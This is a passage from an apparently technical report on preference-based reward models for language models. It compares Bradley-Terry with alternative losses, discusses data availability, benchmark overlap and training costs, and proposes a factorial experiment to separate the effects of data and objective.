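The fit has an R² of 95.2%, but Raychev and colleagues call it descriptive and warn against using it for predictions. For each kind of judge, they fitted three numbers to only eight runs, one per setting. They varied policy size only with a 4B judge and judge size only with a 4B policy, so they did not test the formula's assumption that the two gains add up. The averages also hide uneven steps, such as a drop in the rating from 1,488 to 1,437 between the 8B and 14B reasoning judges, where the formula predicts a rise.

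All the judges in the study learned from the same relabelled preference data, so the results cannot show whether generative reward models follow a data-size law like the one Aouad and colleagues found for scalar models. RM-R1 offers a little evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained the answer-only 32B model on all their pairs instead of about 9,000, roughly an eightfold increase, its average score rose from 76.6 to 77.4. The reasoning version's score rose from 79.2 to 81.2, but that version also gained a stage of reinforcement learning, so the extra pairs may account for only part of the increase.

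## Which combinations of data and objective remain untested, and why?

No open study has tested an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss on millions of preference pairs under matched conditions. Most matched comparisons used 80,000 pairs or fewer, while Skywork's final dataset has 26 million. Getting the data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Skywork released its reward models but apparently not the curated pairs, and building a similar dataset would cost far more than the roughly $4,000 needed to train an 8B reward model on it.

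### How far the tests go

The table lists a large open test of each objective or technique. A test is matched if it includes a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs with the same backbone. The last column shows whether researchers also trained policies with both reward models.

| Objective or technique | Study or model | Data | Matched? | Policies from both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, focal, tempered log and similar losses | Liu and colleagues | 80,000 pairs | Yes | No |
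| Human strength labels as weights or margins | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 6,766 pairs | Yes | No |
| Adaptive margin | Fang and colleagues | About 80,000 pairs | Yes | In role play only |
| Ratings of single answers | ArmoRM | 569,000 rated examples | No | No |
| Ratings and pairs together | *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* | 80,000 pairs | Yes, apart from the added ratings | Yes, in a simulation |
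| Distributions of scores | *Diffusion Reward Models* | The same ratings as ArmoRM | No | One small, unmatched test |
| Vectors in place of scores | Zhang and colleagues | 80,000 pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Chen and colleagues | 72,000 pairs | Only with judges that give a bare verdict | In a separate study of stories |
| Pretraining on differences between policies | Dou and colleagues | 150,000 ranked prompts | Yes | Yes |
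| Text-prediction regulariser | GRM | Over 630,000 pairs | Not at that size | Not at that size |
| Batch size | Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs | Learning rate changed too | No |

The biggest gap is that researchers usually vary either the loss or the dataset size, but seldom both together. A comparison at 80,000 pairs alone cannot show whether a half-point lead would vanish, stay the same or grow at 26 million. RM-R1 comes closest to varying both. Its reasoning judges gained more from extra pairs than its answer-only judges did, but their training method changed along with the amount of data.

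A second gap is how label quality affects each loss. The tempered log loss is meant for noisy labels, but Skywork tested it on pairs that had already been filtered. A fair test would train reward models with several losses on the same pairs, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. There is also no matched comparison between a reasoning judge and a scalar model on the same backbone, even at 72,000 pairs.

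Some objectives need labels that public datasets rarely contain. Tie models need pairs marked as ties, listwise losses need rankings of three or more answers, and personalised models need a record of who supplied each label. Adding millions of ordinary pairs would not make it possible to test these objectives. Outsiders also cannot repeat Meta's work with margins based on preference strength, because nearly half of the Llama 2 pairs are internal.

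### Why so many tests use the same 80,000 pairs

Five of the studies in the table rely mainly on Skywork's first dataset, released in 2024. Chen and colleagues removed pairs in which a formatting marker gives away the rejected answer. Comparisons that kept those pairs partly measured how each loss responds to the marker.

The second dataset is harder to obtain. In its July 2025 release announcement, Skywork (2025) linked to the models, a code repository and the technical report, but not to the dataset. In April 2026 the Liu and colleagues repository still had only three commits, and its front page described the training data and explained how to run the models but offered neither the data nor the training code for download. On the paper's Hugging Face page, where Liu and colleagues had posted their results, a reader asked whether they would release SynPref-40M, but no reply was visible by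 May 2026. The human-verified pairs also appear to be unavailable.

Neither licensing nor privacy seems to explain this. Liu and colleagues write that their sources' licences permit redistribution and that they keep records of the terms and origins. A language model scanned the pool for personal information and flagged about 28,000 pairs, or 0.07%. Fewer than 5,000 of these scored as moderately or highly sensitive, and a second check showed that most contained only indirect details such as an age or a fictional username.

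Other teams could collect the original public datasets and relabel them with a released Skywork model, but this would bias a comparison of objectives. Like the Stage 2 filter, relabeling would remove preference cycles and disagreement between people, so an objective that can model them would have no advantage.

Stack Exchange data would be better for a large test. WorldPM built 15 million preference pairs from the site's votes, and the posts and their scores are public. Researchers could use the vote counts as a rough measure of preference strength to test strength weights, and they could test listwise losses on the many questions that have several answers. The results would reflect the preferences of forum voters, which differ from those of chatbot users.

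### What Skywork has said about other objectives

Skywork says its research will gradually expand to areas "that have not been fully explored, such as alternative training techniques and modeling objectives", but names no method and gives no date. This is the only sentence on the subject in its announcement. Earlier in the announcement, Skywork describes the overall benefit of existing work on objectives, architectures and generative reward models as quite limited.

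Liu and colleagues give a more practical reason for the choice of loss in the technical report. They used Bradley-Terry "primarily for comparability and simplicity", because most open reward models use it. This makes sense for a project about data, since a new loss would have made it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the preference pairs. But if every team reasons this way, no one will test the default loss against alternatives at scale.

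### Shared ancestry

Public leaderboards cannot fill the gap because their entries are too closely related. When Liu and colleagues examined RewardBench, which then had 166 entries, 16 of the top 20 shared a base model or used similar data. Most of the leading entries were first-generation Skywork models or their derivatives. QRM and URM started from the same base models, and INF-ORM and GRM used similar datasets.

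Skywork's data depends partly on an earlier dataset, Preference 700K, which was used to train FsfairX. ArmoRM added attribute scores to FsfairX, and Skywork used ArmoRM to choose most of its 80,000 pairs. Skywork trained its first models on those pairs and later used them as the seed for the 26 million. Stage 1 of the new pipeline also used Preference 700K. A bias in the early labels could therefore persist through several generations of data and models, although Skywork's human annotators corrected some of it.

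Correlated errors limit how much we can learn about objectives from a leaderboard. If the errors of 16 models have an average correlation of 0.8, averaging over them reduces random error only about as much as averaging over 1.2 independent models. Sixteen high scores for the plain loss or its close variants would then be little more informative than one.

### Overlap between training pairs and benchmarks

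Skywork's first dataset shared about 5,000 prompts with RewardBench. For the second, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of any benchmark question. This check misses even exact copies of prompts shorter than 13 words, such as the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

Liu and colleagues later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, this time in the answers as well as the prompts. A language model classified all the new matches as common phrases. They say they allowed no overlap in the human-verified pairs.

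These checks make direct copying an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but nobody outside the team can repeat them without the data. Searches for shared words also miss paraphrases, translations, and pairs built to the same design as a test, such as the OffsetBias pairs that probably helped the first Skywork models on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

Overlap between training and test data can distort a comparison of losses, although it does not automatically favour one loss when all the models train on the same pairs. If all the models have memorised some of the answers, their scores move closer together and a real difference becomes harder to see. A loss that fits rare examples more closely might also gain an advantage that would disappear on new questions.

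### What would one run cost?

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Liu and colleagues do not report an average length, so suppose each answer and its prompt together contain 1,000 tokens. An 8B model would then need

6 × 8 billion parameters × 26 million pairs × 2 answers × 1,000 tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

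At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible sustained speed for a modern training chip, this takes about 1,700 GPU-hours. Skywork trained on 64 H800 chips, which would finish in roughly 27 hours at that speed. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost is about $4,300. Time and cost are proportional to the assumed length, so an average of 2,000 tokens would double both. Skywork's limit of 16,384 tokens caps the total at about 28,000 GPU-hours, ignoring the extra computation that attention requires on long texts.

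Human labels cost more. At Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the 80,000 to 120,000 labels suggested by its weekly rate would cost $8,000 to $84,000. If the number were close to the stated limit of 500,000, the cost could approach $350,000.

Automatic curation may have cost the most. In an example budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.01 for each pair curated automatically in Stage 2. At that rate, processing the stage's 39 million pairs would cost $390,000, about as much as 90 training runs. The rate is only illustrative, and about 5 million pairs needed no new annotation.

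The same budget guide suggests that a team stop adding data once another million curated pairs improves the score by less than about 0.3 points. Skywork's Stage 2 averaged slightly less than that, gaining about seven points from 25 million pairs. At the illustrative prices, each of those points cost around $56,000. A loss function that added half a point would therefore be worth about $28,000 in curation, enough to pay for six full training runs to search for one.

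Reasoning judges take more compute to test. Having an 8B judge write seven 1,000-token judgements for each of the 26 million pairs, and then training on them, would take about 4.7 times as many operations as the Bradley-Terry run. The difference in chip time would be larger still, because the judge also has to read each pair and chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in training.

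### An experiment to separate data from objective

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several choices, could separate the effects. A first stage might use these:

| Choice | Versions |
|---|---|
| Objective | Bradley-Terry, Bradley-Terry with a temperature, tempered log, vector model |
| Number of pairs | 300,000 and 3 million |
| Labels | Original and corrected, for the same pairs |
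| Backbone | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B |
| Random seeds | Three |

The temperature version is a control because it has the same best solution as the plain loss. The tempered log loss tests whether a bounded penalty can replace cleaning the data, and the vector model tests whether allowing cyclic preferences helps.

Language models guided by human-labelled examples should supply the corrected labels. No scalar reward model should filter these labels, because it would favour Bradley-Terry. At Skywork's illustrative prices, 3 million machine labels would cost $150,000, and 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each would add $25,000. The smaller dataset should be a random sample of the larger one, so that only the number of pairs changes.

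Each objective needs the same amount of tuning. Eight trials for every combination of objective, labels and backbone would let researchers try several learning rates and loss-specific settings. They should choose the best trial on separate validation pairs and use the benchmarks only at the end. If each trial trains on 300,000 pairs, the 128 trials take about 2,600 GPU-hours. The 96 main runs take about 10,600 more, for a total computing cost of around $33,000.

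Repeated runs matter because the expected differences are small. The two versions of Skywork's first 8B model, trained with and without the overlapping prompts, differ by 1.0 points on the seven-benchmark average, and the two versions of the 27B model differ by 0.7. If chance caused those differences, the standard deviation of a single run would be about 0.6 points. Comparing one run per loss would then reliably detect only gaps of at least about 2.4 points. The factorial design has 24 runs per objective and could detect an average gap of about 0.5 points, or a change in that gap of about one point between the two dataset sizes.

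The experiment should measure more than benchmark accuracy. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that changing the question in the prompt raised INF-ORM's accuracy on utilitarian ethics from 41.7% to 69.3%, a larger change than the loss could plausibly cause. The experiment should therefore use more than one prompt format and fix them all in advance. It also needs new test pairs with several human labels each, including some sets of three answers in which annotators compare every pair, because the vector model's main advantage would not show up without them.

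Policies need a fair comparison too. Each reward model should train a policy from its own backbone's family, because mismatches hurt results in experiments by Malik and colleagues. The spread of reward scores depends on the loss, so researchers should adjust β until every policy reaches the same KL divergence. The vector model can score an answer by how strongly it prefers that answer, on average, to the policy's other answers. People who did not label the training pairs should then compare the policies' answers without knowing which objective produced them. With 1,000 independent comparisons between two policies, the margin of error on the win rate is about three percentage points.

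A simple way to summarise the benchmark results is to fit, for each objective and separately for each kind of label and each backbone,

score = A + B × log₂(number of pairs / 300,000)

where A is the score at 300,000 pairs and B is the gain from each doubling. The view that data matters most predicts that A and B differ between objectives by no more than they do between Bradley-Terry and its placebo, while corrected labels add several points whatever the loss. The view that the objective matters predicts that an alternative has a clearly higher A on both backbones, that its B is at least as high, and that its policies win more comparisons.

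The gain from a better loss can also be converted into an equivalent amount of data. If an alternative loss scores 0.5 points higher and each doubling of the data adds 1.5 points, switching to it raises the score as much as using 2^(0.5/1.5), or 1.26, times as much data. At 26 million pairs, that equals almost 7 million extra pairs.

If an alternative objective did better only on the original labels, not the corrected ones, it would be a cheaper substitute for curation, useful mainly to teams that cannot afford to clean their data. If benchmark scores were equal but policies trained with one objective's reward model won more often, the likely reason would be the spacing of its reward scores, and accuracy tests would be the wrong way to choose a loss. If the best objective changed with the backbone, there would be no general ranking of losses, and developers would have to repeat the comparison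 for each new model family.

A second stage could compare Bradley-Terry with the strongest alternative objective on 26 million pairs with corrected labels, using both backbones and three seeds. Those 12 runs would cost about $52,000 in computing. Many laboratories could afford this if Skywork released its data, but the data would have to include the pairs Skywork discarded using its reward models for the test to be fair to the alternative.
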